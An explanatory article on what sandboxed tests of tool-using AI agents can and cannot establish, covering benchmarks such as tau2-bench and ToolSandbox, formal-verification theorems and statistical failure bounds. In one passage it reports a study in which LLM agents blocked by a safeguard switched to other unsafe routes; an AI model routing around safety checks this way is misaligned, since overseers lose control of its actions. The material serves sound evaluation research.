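# What sandboxed tests of tool-using AI agents can and cannot cover

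## Agents, sandboxes and state schemas

A tool-using agent is a language model that repeatedly calls software tools, reads what they return and decides what to do next. Companies use them to answer customers, maintain data and change software. Before an agent works on real accounts, its developers usually test it in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which tool calls act on stand-ins for real systems. A sandbox for a shop's refund agent might hold a small database of invented orders and a few functions that read and change them. The sandbox represents the world as a fixed list of variables and lets the agent act through a fixed set of tools.

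The shop itself has no such list. Its staff edit records, its payment provider has outages, and its customers write things that no test author thought of. Aerospace and communication-protocol engineers faced the same problem before language models existed, because they also check finite models of systems that no model fully describes.

### The loop and the sandbox

A program called the agent harness runs the loop, which *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes. The harness sends the model a context containing the instructions, the earlier actions and the earlier tool results. The model returns text. If the text contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The model can therefore interact with an order system only through text that the harness passes in both directions. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*,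 a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together.

Tool calls can change files and processes on the local machine and records in remote services. In operating-system terms, a sandbox is often a container, which isolates processes and their view of the file system. A container limits the damage from a bad command, but as Guo and colleagues point out, the state of remote services lies outside it. An agent inside a container can still issue a real refund through a payment provider. Test builders therefore also replace the remote services with programs that answer the same calls from a local database. In agent testing, "sandbox" usually covers these programs too.

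The state schema is the design of that database. It lists the variables the environment uses to represent the world and the values each variable can take. The tool interface determines which variables the agent can read and which it can change. At the end of the run, a grader, which is a program or another model, decides whether the run passed.

### How one benchmark works

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used example from Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. Its retail database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent has 13 tools, six that read and seven that write. The telecom database is much smaller, with five plans, nine lines and four customers. A second language model plays the customer, and in telecom it also has a simulated phone with 30 tools.

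The formal core is a transition function, T: S × A → S × O, which takes the current state and an action and returns a new state and an observation. The state S consists of the databases and the log of everything that has happened so far. An action is a tool call or a message. The observation is what the agent or the customer then reads.

In one telecom task the customer's phone shows "No Service". Before the conversation starts, two set-up functions turn airplane mode on and unseat the SIM card. The agent asks for a phone number, looks up the customer's record and asks the customer to check the phone. The customer model calls a status tool and reports that airplane mode is on. The agent advises turning it off, so the customer model calls the tool that toggles airplane mode, which flips one field in the phone's database. The phone still has no signal, so the agent asks about the SIM card.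 The customer model reseats the card, and the status bar shows full signal.

The grader then runs one function on the final state to test whether the service status equals "connected". In telecom, the agent's route doesn't affect the score. In other domains, Barres and colleagues use other checks, such as comparing the final database with the expected one and confirming that the agent told the customer certain facts. Anthropic separates the transcript of a run from its outcome for this reason. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

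A check on the end state alone can miss harm done along the way. *TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), an Apple benchmark with 34 tools and 1,032 test cases, also scores intermediate events. Milestones are events that must happen, such as switching on the cellular service before sending a message. Minefields are events that must not happen, and a run that matches one scores zero whatever else it achieved. The test author has to write the criteria for both end states and intermediate events in advance, and may not foresee every good solution. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did.

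Scores on these benchmarks have risen quickly. GPT-4.1 passed 34% of the telecom tasks when Barres and colleagues published them. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a later port of the benchmark to an open collection of tests, reports that GPT-5 passed 94% of tasks in telecom, 83% in retail and 58% in airline. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, which Barres dates to March 2026, corrected faulty tasks in the older domains and added a banking domain, where the best model at release passed about a quarter of the tasks. Pass rates for the same kind of agent can therefore vary widely with the database and the task list.

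### A refund agent with 60 states

A smaller, invented case makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose that a refund agent's sandbox has four variables.

| Variable | Permitted values | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Order status | pending, processed, delivered, cancelled, return requested | 5 |
| Payment method | gift card, PayPal, credit card | 3 |
| Refund issued | yes, no | 2 |
| Customer tier | standard, premium | 2 |

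The schema can express 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60 states. Set-up functions can write any of them into the database, so a suite of 60 tests can start one test from each state. Coverage is the share of a declared set of items that the tests exercised, so this suite has full coverage of the 60 states.

That figure counts only states, not what the agent does in them. With 13 tools, as in the retail domain of τ²-bench, there are 780 pairs of a state and a tool, even before varying the arguments of each call.

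Now suppose that five further yes/no facts affect whether a refund is right:

- a colleague changed this record since it was read
- the customer has complained about the same order through another channel
- the account that would receive the money has closed
- an earlier refund request still awaits confirmation from the payment provider
- the refund policy changed after someone wrote the agent's instructions

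None of these five yes/no variables has a field in the schema. Together they split each of the 60 states into 2⁵ = 32 situations, for a total of 1,920. The sandbox treats all five as "no", so the suite visited only 60 of the 1,920 situations, or 3.1%. With k missing yes/no variables, the share is 1/2ᵏ regardless of the schema's size, so a schema with ten customer tiers would cover the same share as one with two. Five more missing variables would reduce it to about 0.1%.

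The 3.1% figure counts situations without weighting them by how often they occur. If each of the five facts holds in 1% of real cases, independently of the others, about 95% of cases fall in situations the suite visited. The agent may also handle unvisited situations well. But the coverage report shows 100% however common or harmful the missing facts are.

### What the tests can miss

If the suite had visited only 54 of the 60 states, the remaining six would be unexercised states, which the schema can express but no test reaches. A coverage report would list them, and a tester could add six tests. τ²-bench has a similar gap, but in tasks rather than states. Barres and colleagues used a program to combine small telecom faults into 2,285 tasks and kept a balanced sample of 114, about 5%. Running the other 2,171 would cost money but require no new modelling.

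The colleague's edit is an unmodelled variable, meaning something that affects real-world outcomes but has no field in the schema. Running more tests in the same sandbox will not vary it. Someone first has to think of it, add a field for it and write code that makes the field affect the tools.

An omitted state is a situation in the real system that has no counterpart in the test environment. The five unmodelled variables produce 1,860 omitted states (1,920 minus 60). States can also be omitted when every variable has a field, for example if the real warehouse can mark an order as "lost in transit" but the schema's order status lacks that value. A missing value is easier to repair than a missing variable, because a tester can often find it by comparing the schema with the live database, whereas an unmodelled variable may have no column in either.

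Timing is a separate difficulty. In τ²-bench, one party acts per turn, and the databases change only when the agent or the simulated customer calls a tool, so nothing changes while the agent deliberates. The customer's instructions even forbid it to use a tool that the agent has not asked for. In the refund example, the agent might read "refund issued: no", a colleague might then issue the refund, and the agent might issue it again. Both values of that field are among the 60 states and the suite has visited both, but it has no test in which something other than the agent changes the field between the agent's reading and its action. Adding a yes/no field for "a colleague changed this record" would capture the result of such a change, but testing the agent's reaction also requires the change to happen after the agent reads the record and before it acts.

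Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark has no tools like a timer, which returns at once and interrupts later. Sandboxed tests also leave out slow processes. Under the retail policy in τ²-bench, card refunds take five to seven business days, but a test run ends with the conversation, before the refund would arrive.

State schemas also don't capture the wording of what tools return. A conventional program reads only a field such as "refunded: true", but a language model reads the whole text. A tool could report the same state as a bare field, as a sentence saying that the provider has received the request, or in a long record with a customer's angry note in the middle, and each would be a different input to the agent. In a sandbox, the programmer who wrote the tool has usually chosen the wording, except in emulated environments, where a language model writes the responses.

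Lu and colleagues varied the descriptions from which the agent learns what each tool does. When they removed the summary line, GPT-4o's average score fell from 75.0 to 69.3, while Claude 3 Opus's rose from 68.6 to 71.5. The tools and the underlying states were the same. These models are from 2024, and some of the difference may be noise, but a count of states does not capture variation in tool descriptions.

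### Why developers use sandboxes all the same

The clearest reason to test agents in a sandbox is safety. An agent writes and executes commands without human review, and Guo and colleagues note that it may break a production system before the user notices the mistake. Sandboxed tests can expose a bug such as a double refund before it affects customers' money.

Repeatability matters almost as much, because language models can behave differently from run to run. In Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, each attempt at a task gets fresh tool processes with the same initial records, so earlier attempts cannot affect later ones. Microsoft ran 507 tasks 20 times each on 12 models. GPT-5.4, the best of them, passed 128 tasks on all 20 attempts and 45 on none. Since the starting records were identical, the mixed results on the remaining tasks must come from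 the models in the loop. *T1-Bench* (2026) also bases its claim to reproducibility on fixed datasets and executable tools. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that ToolSandbox's results are harder to reproduce because a few of its tools query real web services, for instance for the weather.

Sandboxes are also cheap compared with using people. Running every task in τ²-bench once cost Barres and colleagues about $40, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer. Longer runs and repeated trials cost more, and according to Inspect Evals, the airline domain alone can use 60 million tokens (the word fragments providers charge for).

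A sandbox allows fair comparison because every model can face the same customers and records. Researchers can also change one part and keep the rest fixed. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaces the simulated customer in the original τ-bench with real people across 165 tasks, while keeping the agent and the grader the same. On a live service, the customers, orders and software would all change between trials.

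These advantages and omissions both come from the benchmark's control over its environment. According to Microsoft, grading by final state works only if the benchmark controls the starting point and every way the state can change. An unscripted colleague who edits the order mid-conversation violates that condition, because either the colleague or the agent could have caused a wrong final record. A tester can script the colleague, but then the edit is one more item on the fixed list. The simulated customers in τ²-bench show the same tradeoff. Barres and colleagues checked conversations by hand and found that these customers made errors in 40% of the retail ones and 16% of the telecom ones. They attribute the lower telecom rate to tighter constraints on what the simulated customer can do, but real customers have no such constraints.

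By itself, a pass in the sandbox shows only that the agent met the grader's criteria with one set of records, one simulated customer and one phrasing of the tool results. Any broader conclusion about its behaviour on the live system requires assuming that whatever the schema leaves out does not change what the agent should do or what it does, or does so rarely enough to be acceptable. Tests in the same sandbox cannot establish that assumption.

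## What a finite model can prove about a larger system

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Several of its theorems let engineers answer a question about a larger system by checking a finite model of it. Each theorem has a premise about what the model leaves out. The strictest premise is that the missing facts make no difference. Weaker premises can also support a proof, and engineers can often show that they hold for conventional programs.

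### Models that allow more than the real system

*Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) treats a system as a set of states, some of them initial, and a relation R that lists the allowed steps from one state to the next. A function h maps every real state to a state of a smaller model, so several real states can share one model state. The model must allow a step from a to b whenever R(s, t) holds for at least one pair of real states s and t with h(s) = a and h(t) = b.

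A model that meets this condition is an over-approximation, which allows every behaviour of the real system and possibly more. So if no run of the model breaks a rule, no run of the real system can break it. Clarke and colleagues prove this for a large class of properties that must hold on every run, including safety properties, which forbid some bad event (for example, "no order ever receives two refunds"). The theorem doesn't extend to claims that a certain run exists, such as "there is a way to cancel the order", because the model may contain a run that the real system lacks.

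The extra behaviours can cause false alarms. Lecture slides from VCLA (2012), a centre for logic and algorithms in Vienna, use a traffic light and merge its yellow and green states into "go". Since green can turn to yellow, the model allows a step from "go" to "go". The light never stays red forever in the model, so the same is true of the real light. But the model can also run red, go, go, go forever, which breaks the rule that the light always turns red again. The real light obeys that rule, so the endless "go" is a spurious counterexample created by the merging. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000) automated the repair in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*. A program analyses the counterexample and refines the model; in this example, that would mean splitting "go" back into green and yellow.

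Choosing what to merge takes knowledge of the system. In their 1994 paper, Clarke and colleagues checked a multiplier for 16-bit numbers by replacing one factor and the result with their remainders after division by 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32 in turn. The remainder of a product depends only on the remainders of its factors, so the merged values must behave alike. The five divisors have no common factors and multiply to 110,880, which exceeds the 65,536 possible results, so the five remainders together determine the result. The check took slightly less than 30 minutes on a workstation of the time. Checking the same formulas without merging was impractical.

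A model is exact if real states that it treats as the same always behave alike, so that the facts it leaves out make no difference. A property then holds in the model if and only if it holds in the real system. In the experience of Clarke and colleagues, requiring exactness leaves little room to simplify the model.

An under-approximation is a model that allows only some of the real system's behaviours. Every run of the model is also a possible run of the real system, so if the model fails, the real system can fail in the same way. A pass gives no information about runs that the model leaves out.

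| Model | No run of the model breaks the rule | Some run of the model breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation | The real system obeys the rule | The failure may be spurious |
| Under-approximation | The real system may still break the rule | The failure is real |
| Neither | The real system may still break the rule | The failure may be spurious |

### Why a sandbox is often neither

The 60-state refund sandbox has no field for whether a colleague has changed the record. It treats the answer as always "no", which removes every behaviour in which a colleague does change it. An over-approximation could also omit the field, but it would have to allow both values at every step. Omitting a variable therefore removes behaviours only when the builder fixes its value instead of leaving it free.

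If the sandbox differed from the real system only in its fixed variables, it would be an under-approximation, and every failure in it could also happen in the real system. But test builders also write stubs, which are stand-in functions that return a prepared reply. Suppose the payment stub always returns "refund accepted" but stores no transaction. A careful agent looks up the transaction, finds none, concludes that the payment failed and issues the refund again, so the grader records a double refund. The real provider would have a record of the first payment, so the agent would have no reason to repeat it. The sandbox also misses the real double refund that can follow a colleague's edit. A pass in the sandbox therefore doesn't guarantee a pass in the shop, and someone has to check by hand whether the sandbox's failures could happen there. Errors made by simulated customers also add behaviours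 that the real system doesn't have.

A team could improve the sandbox by making the stub consistent and letting a simulated colleague edit the record at any moment. That still wouldn't yield a proof, because the theorem requires a check of every run of the model and a test suite executes only some. Clarke and colleagues could verify a circuit with more than 10^1300 reachable states because a compact formula represented all of the circuit's possible steps at once. Nobody has a comparable formula for a large language model, so a tester usually has to run one to find out what it does with an input.

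One simple over-approximation of the agent lets it make any tool call at any time. Anything proved about this simplified agent holds whichever language model is used, whatever text it reads and however it picks its words. For example, if all refunds, including those made by staff, go through a payment tool that refuses a second refund for the same order, a checker can prove that no order is refunded twice. It cannot prove a rule that depends on the agent's judgement, such as "The agent refunds only customers who asked for a refund", because the simplified agent could refund anyone. The counterexample it finds may be spurious, meaning that the real agent would never do this, but ruling it out would require a proven limit on what the language model does in a given conversation.

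Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the behaviour of LLM agents. They note that agents generate their plans stochastically and that the plans may be open-ended, which conflicts with the assumptions of classical model checking. A proof also covers a rule only as someone has written it down, and on one benchmark, between 24.8% and 34.2% of language models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. In one study on τ-bench, a safeguard stopped 94% of the unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation, because they switched to other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of seven of their nine main findings as very low.

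### The W-method and its bound on hidden states

Abstraction requires a model of the system's inner steps. Conformance testing looks like a better fit for a language model because it treats the implementation as a black box and compares its responses with a specification. The specification is a finite-state machine that takes one input at a time. The current state and the input together determine its output and next state. For example, a refund procedure might have five states (waiting for an order number, order found, eligibility confirmed, refund issued, case closed) and ten inputs, each a kind of customer message or tool result.

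Without further assumptions, no finite set of tests can prove that an implementation follows the procedure. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that if the longest test has N inputs, the implementation can behave correctly for N inputs and differently afterwards. The tester therefore has to declare a fault domain, the set of machines the implementation might be. A common choice is the set of all machines with at most m states.

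Vasilevskii (1973) and, independently, Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design*, showed how to build a test suite that a machine in that domain passes if and only if it is correct. This is now called the W-method. Chow limited the claim to control structures that a finite-state machine can represent, and tried the method by hand on the designs of three systems.

*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) restates the construction for a tester who allows for e states beyond the specified ones. Each test joins three input sequences. The first comes from a state cover, a set of sequences that together reach every specified state. The second is any sequence of up to e + 1 inputs. The third comes from a characterisation set, which contains, for any two states that differ in behaviour, at least one sequence that produces different outputs from them.

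With no extra states, the middle is at most one input. The suite goes to each state, tries each input there and uses the end sequences to confirm that the machine has moved to the right state. One test might supply an order number, report that the order is too old for a refund, and then ask for the refund anyway to see which state the machine is in. Extra states can hide a fault further along. For instance, an implementation might handle the first rejected payment correctly but mishandle the second. The suite uses longer middles to reach such faults.

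The number of tests rises steeply with e, the assumed maximum number of extra states. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives it as of the order n² · p^(e+1), for n specified states and p inputs. For the refund procedure with no extra state, that is 5² × 10 = 250. A direct count gives a slightly lower figure of at most 5 × 11 × 4 = 220 tests, because the state cover needs five sequences, there are 11 possible middles (no input or one of ten), and four sequences are always enough to tell five states apart.

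| Extra states | n² · p^(e+1) | Direct count, at most | Time for the larger figure at one minute per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 220 | about 4 hours |
| 2 | 25,000 | 22,220 | about 17 days |
| 4 | 2,500,000 | 2,222,220 | nearly 5 years |

*Industrial-Strength Model-Based Testing* (2013) acknowledges that running such a suite in full is generally infeasible. Working towards one is still useful because each added test raises assurance, whereas tests chosen by intuition may only repeat what earlier ones covered. A tester who cares about a single requirement can also use fewer tests. In an example from *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021), four tests are enough to show that a three-state implementation meets one requirement, although a fifth shows that the implementation differs from the reference model.

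The number of extra states is the hardest premise to justify. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) calls it hard to estimate in practice. Vaandrager and Melse see no sensible way to keep the bound small for a black box, since each additional yes/no variable can double the number of states. If the refund implementation also reacts to whether the customer has complained before, its five states can become ten, and covering those five extra states takes about 25 million tests.

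Vaandrager and Melse replace the limit on the number of states with the assumption that every state of the implementation lies within k inputs of a state that the state cover reaches. They prove that several established methods, including the W-method, catch every fault under this assumption without any change to the tests. For the refund procedure with k = 2, their formula allows implementations with up to 511 states, while the older guarantee for the same tests allowed up to seven. For their own example, a model of the FreeBSD TCP server with 55 states and 13 inputs, it allows up to 9,309. The assumption suits faults close to normal use, but it doesn't cover a machine that works like a combination lock and misbehaves only after one particular long sequence of inputs.

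The method requires every test to start from the same initial state. This is easy for a language-driven agent with no memory between conversations, because clearing the context resets it. The method also requires the agent to be deterministic, which is harder because most agents choose their words by random sampling. An agent that passes a test once may fail it the next time. In Microsoft's repeated runs, GPT-5.4 had mixed results on about two-thirds of the tasks.

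Some of that variation is harmless, since two differently worded confirmations can both be correct. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) proves that W-type suites remain complete when outputs only have to be similar to the expected ones, provided the sequences in the characterisation set "strongly separate" the states. An ordinary characterisation set isn't enough because a vague reply such as "we are handling your refund" could resemble the expected replies of two different states. The result covers variation in wording, but not an agent that issues the refund on one attempt and refuses it on the next.

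The number of states has a finite upper bound. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^500,000 different full contexts. This bound is too large to be useful for testing, but it also overstates the problem, because the W-method counts only states that differ in behaviour. If the agent responds to nearly all of those contexts as the five-state procedure requires, there may be few extra states. However, the W-method needs that number in advance, and no one can determine it from the model's weights.

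Long histories are also a problem for the distance premise, because some harnesses shorten the conversation once it fills the context. An agent might follow the refund policy until the harness cuts the policy from the history after 60 messages, and a suite with middles of three inputs would stop long before then.

### Programs that only copy and compare data

Each of the refund procedure's ten inputs is a kind of message that stands for countless actual messages. *Industrial-Strength Model-Based Testing* notes that the exhaustive strategies typically assume data types with few enough values to list, and that larger types must be divided into classes in a way that can be justified. For some programs, a theorem justifies the division.

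A program is data-independent with respect to a type of data if it can only input, output and copy values of that type and test them for equality. Lazić, Newcomb and Roscoe (2004) credit the idea to Wolper's 1986 work in *On model checking data-independent systems with arrays without reset*. Communication protocols are a typical example, since they deliver a message without acting on its content.

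Suppose a program compares the order number a customer gave with the one on a record. Replacing each order number, while keeping different numbers different, changes nothing in the program's behaviour except the numbers themselves. The comparison therefore has only two cases, equal and unequal, and two order numbers are enough to produce both. A program that holds three order numbers has five cases: all equal, all different, and three ways for exactly two to match. Three order numbers are enough to produce all five, whether the shop has 1,000 orders or a billion. As Lazić and colleagues note, only the size of the data type affects observable behaviour.

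A single proof can cover every possible input value. Clarke and colleagues checked a program that copies an eight-bit input to its output. They tracked only whether each variable equals a constant c. Because c was arbitrary, they proved with one check that the copy is correct for all 256 values.

Clarke and colleagues call the class of data-independent programs "fairly small". Even programs that store data in arrays take extra work to verify. Lazić and colleagues verified an interface that returns the majority value from three unreliable memories on each read. Their result holds for every memory size and every type of stored data. With arrays, however, their procedure for a broad class of properties can wrongly reject a correct program. They also exclude an operation that resets a whole array, because it would weaken the results.

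Even a conventional program isn't data-independent in the refund amount if it sends refunds above $100 to a supervisor, because that rule tests whether one amount is larger than another, not just whether two amounts are equal. A tester can at least find the threshold in the program's code and choose values just below and above it.

A language model violates the premise more thoroughly, because it acts on the content of nearly everything it reads. It has to do this to understand a complaint, but the same network also processes the order number, the customer's name and the product description, and nothing in its construction restricts it to copying and comparing them. A product description containing "this item always qualifies for a full refund" might affect the decision, so three sample descriptions can't stand for all the others the way three order numbers can.

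For some fields, developers can restore the premise that the model's behaviour cannot depend on the actual value. The harness shows the model a placeholder such as "ORDER_1", uses the same placeholder for equal values, and inserts the actual value only when the model calls a tool. This works for identifiers that the model only passes along, but not for the customer's message, which the model has to read.

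### One test that stands for a class

Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, give a general account of what a tester assumes when a few inputs stand for many. They write it as an implication:

H + Success(T) ⇒ Correctness

Passing a set of tests proves that a program is correct if certain hypotheses about the program hold. Stronger hypotheses allow fewer tests. At one extreme, assuming that the program is correct makes tests unnecessary. If an incorrect program passes the tests, it must violate at least one of the hypotheses.

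A uniformity hypothesis holds that if a property is true for one value in a class, it is true for every value in the class. Bernot and colleagues call this a strong hypothesis that may seem unreasonable at first, but point out that testers often assume it without stating it. A regularity hypothesis holds that if a property is true for all inputs up to complexity k, it is true for all inputs. For a function that inserts a number into a sorted list, under a regularity hypothesis of level 3, testers can use lists of zero, one and two elements to represent all lists.

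The choice of classes matters. Bernot and colleagues consider a function that checks whether a list is sorted. Its definition has four cases, depending on whether the first two numbers are in order and whether the rest of the list is sorted. Two tests with arbitrarily chosen numbers can both fall into the same case. Bernot and colleagues therefore split the inputs according to the cases in the specification and assume uniformity only within each part.

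Another example shows how a hidden variable makes a reasonable hypothesis fail. A stack is a data structure from which a program removes the most recently added item first. In the faulty version, a hidden counter records how many items the program has added since the last removal. When the counter equals one, reading the top item returns the stack's height instead. The usual way to compare two stacks is to compare their heights, then read and remove the items one by one. This procedure never reads the top right after exactly one addition, so it never triggers the bug. Two stacks can therefore look identical in every such comparison and still behave differently after the next addition. The counter isn't part of the specification, so a tester who works only from the specification has no reason to look for it.

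For the refund agent, a uniformity hypothesis could be that one polite request to return a delivered parcel represents all requests about delivered parcels. A regularity hypothesis could be that conversations of up to ten turns represent longer ones. As with the sorted list, the specification suggests how to divide requests into classes, by whether the parcel was delivered and whether it is within the return period. In a conventional program, a tester can also look for branches in the code that the specification doesn't mention. A language model has no such readable branches. Its responses could change with the language of the message, a spelling mistake or a detail that the policy treats as irrelevant, and the policy doesn't show where those changes might occur. Regularity isn't guaranteed either, because long conversations contain material that short ones don't.

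However, language models learn from enormous numbers of differently worded texts, and they are useful largely because they respond to what a request means. A conventional program that searches for the word "refund" misses "I want my money back", whereas a language model usually treats both as requests for a refund. When classes are defined by meaning, the model may therefore behave much more uniformly within each class than the keyword program does.

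Experiments that vary the wording and keep the task fixed can help test whether a model responds uniformly to differently worded messages. Lu and colleagues' results with shortened tool descriptions hint that the 2024 models did not behave exactly uniformly. More repetitions can refute a uniformity hypothesis or make it more plausible, but they can't prove it for messages that no one has tried.

A premise that is only approximately true supports a weaker conclusion. Suppose 99% of the messages in each class lead to the same result as the tested one. If a conversation depends on ten such classes and the exceptions are independent, about 90% of conversations avoid every exception (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904). Customers' messages are also not a random sample from each class, because someone who wants an undeserved refund can keep rephrasing the request until one of the exceptions turns up.

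## What passed tests say about failure rates

A team that cannot prove that its agent never issues a double refund can still use passed tests to estimate an upper limit on how often it does. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent random draws from the cases the agent will meet in use, but it assumes nothing about how the agent works inside. Drawing tests this way for the refund agent would mean picking real cases at random rather than writing one test for each of the 60 states.

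### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the agent fails a randomly drawn case with probability p. The chance that it passes n independent cases in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance, and treat anything higher as implausible. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

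For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Passes without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |

The limit is not an estimate of the failure rate. An agent that fails one case in 150 still has a 13% chance of passing 300 in a row, and if it does, its result looks the same as that of an agent that fails one case in a million. GPT-5.4 could still fail almost 14% of the time on a task it passed on all 20 attempts in Microsoft's runs.

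Repeating tests can also inflate n. A team could reach 300 passes by running 60 tests five times each. The repeats show how much results vary with the model's random sampling, but they cover only 60 cases. As evidence about new cases, the 300 runs count as 300 independent tests if the agent is equally likely to fail on every case, but as only 60 if each case either always passes or always fails.

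If a test fails and a developer rewrites the agent's instructions, the count of passed tests also starts again, because the earlier passes belong to a different agent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. They see no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

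They also stress that a reliability figure applies only to a program in a particular environment. The same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others, and in 1993 they knew of no way to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another. Benchmarks rarely try to match an environment in this sense. The 114 telecom tasks in τ²-bench are a balanced selection of fault combinations, so an agent's pass rate on them does not estimate its pass rate with a phone company's customers.

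### One failure in a billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of about 3/t failures per hour after t hours without a failure. Showing that a system meets a target of one failure in a billion hours therefore takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on one machine. The target comes from civil aviation. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini estimate about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

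Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. This means a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years with one test unit and 114 years with 10,000 units, and such systems are so expensive that testing more than ten is rarely possible.

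Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by extrapolating from the bugs they found and fixed. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bug fixes. If the trend continued, developers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, because the last bugs cause failures least often. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of execution.

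Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument, which starts from an observer's prior belief and updates it with the test results. If the observer begins with no opinion and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is t₀ / (t₀ + t). The observer must therefore see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more. Only a strong prior belief reduces this requirement, and they looked for evidence that could justify one. A developer's good record provides little support. After ten successful projects out of ten, an observer who began with no opinion should give the next project an 11/12 (92%) chance of success.

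These arguments concern extreme targets. Littlewood and Strigini accept that testing can establish modest ones, and they mention British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding safety level but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

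Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that a tester can run much faster than real time. A system that receives one input a day, with tests lasting a tenth of a second, would need 1.3 years of testing instead of 1.14 million. They set the exception aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. A refund agent is closer to the exception because a sandbox can run many copies of it at once. It also doesn't have to meet aviation's target for failure rates. If a simulated conversation costs ten cents, 30,000 cost $3,000, while 3 billion would cost $300 million. A shop can often afford enough tests for the failure rates that matter to it, but making those tests resemble its own cases is harder.

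### Situations seen only once

A clean test record also doesn't show how much of the variety in the agent's work the tests covered. Testers can estimate the chance that the next run will bring a new kind of situation with the Good–Turing method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 after working with Alan Turing. They sort the runs by kind of situation, count the kinds that occurred exactly once, and divide by the total number of runs. If 30 kinds occurred once in 1,000 runs, the chance that the next run brings a new kind is about 3%.

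The reason is that if one run is removed from the sample, the other 999 lack its situation exactly when that situation occurred only once, which is true of 30 of the 1,000 runs. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) notes that the estimate is therefore unbiased for a sample one run smaller, and that its bias for the full sample shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The runs must be drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

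Chance error is a bigger concern than bias. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. With 1,000 runs, the typical error in the worst case is 2.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the 3% in the example, although most distributions give smaller errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a looser guarantee that covers every distribution with 95% confidence. It puts the error within about 16 percentage points for 1,000 runs and 1.6 for 100,000. Lee and Böhme used a genetic algorithm to find estimators with roughly 80% of the Good–Turing estimate's mean squared error.

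*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the method to software testing, borrowing it from ecologists, who use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Each test input counts as an animal, and each path through the program counts as a species. Böhme tested an image-processing library with a fuzzer, a tool that generates test inputs in bulk by making random changes. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, which gives an estimated 7-in-a-million chance that the next input takes a new path. After 24 hours, the estimate was below one in a million. No input had crashed the library, so a crash would count as a new species, and the estimate is therefore also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one.

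The Good–Turing figure is a weak limit on crashes alone. The zero-failure bound for 63.6 million clean inputs would be about 5 in 100 million, more than a hundred times lower. But the Good–Turing figure also indicates how much behaviour the fuzzer has yet to reach and whether another day of testing is worth the money.

Fuzzers also violate the independence assumption, because they build new inputs from earlier ones that produced new behavior. Böhme tested the estimators on six programs, using 8.2 months of computing time in total, and found that they still became more accurate with more inputs. His related method for extrapolating code coverage failed when coverage jumped suddenly. Ten minutes into the image-library run, it predicted that the fuzzer would have executed 71.7% of the program's statements five minutes later, but the true figure was 83.3%. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical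 Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a way to assess estimates of how much code a fuzzer can reach.

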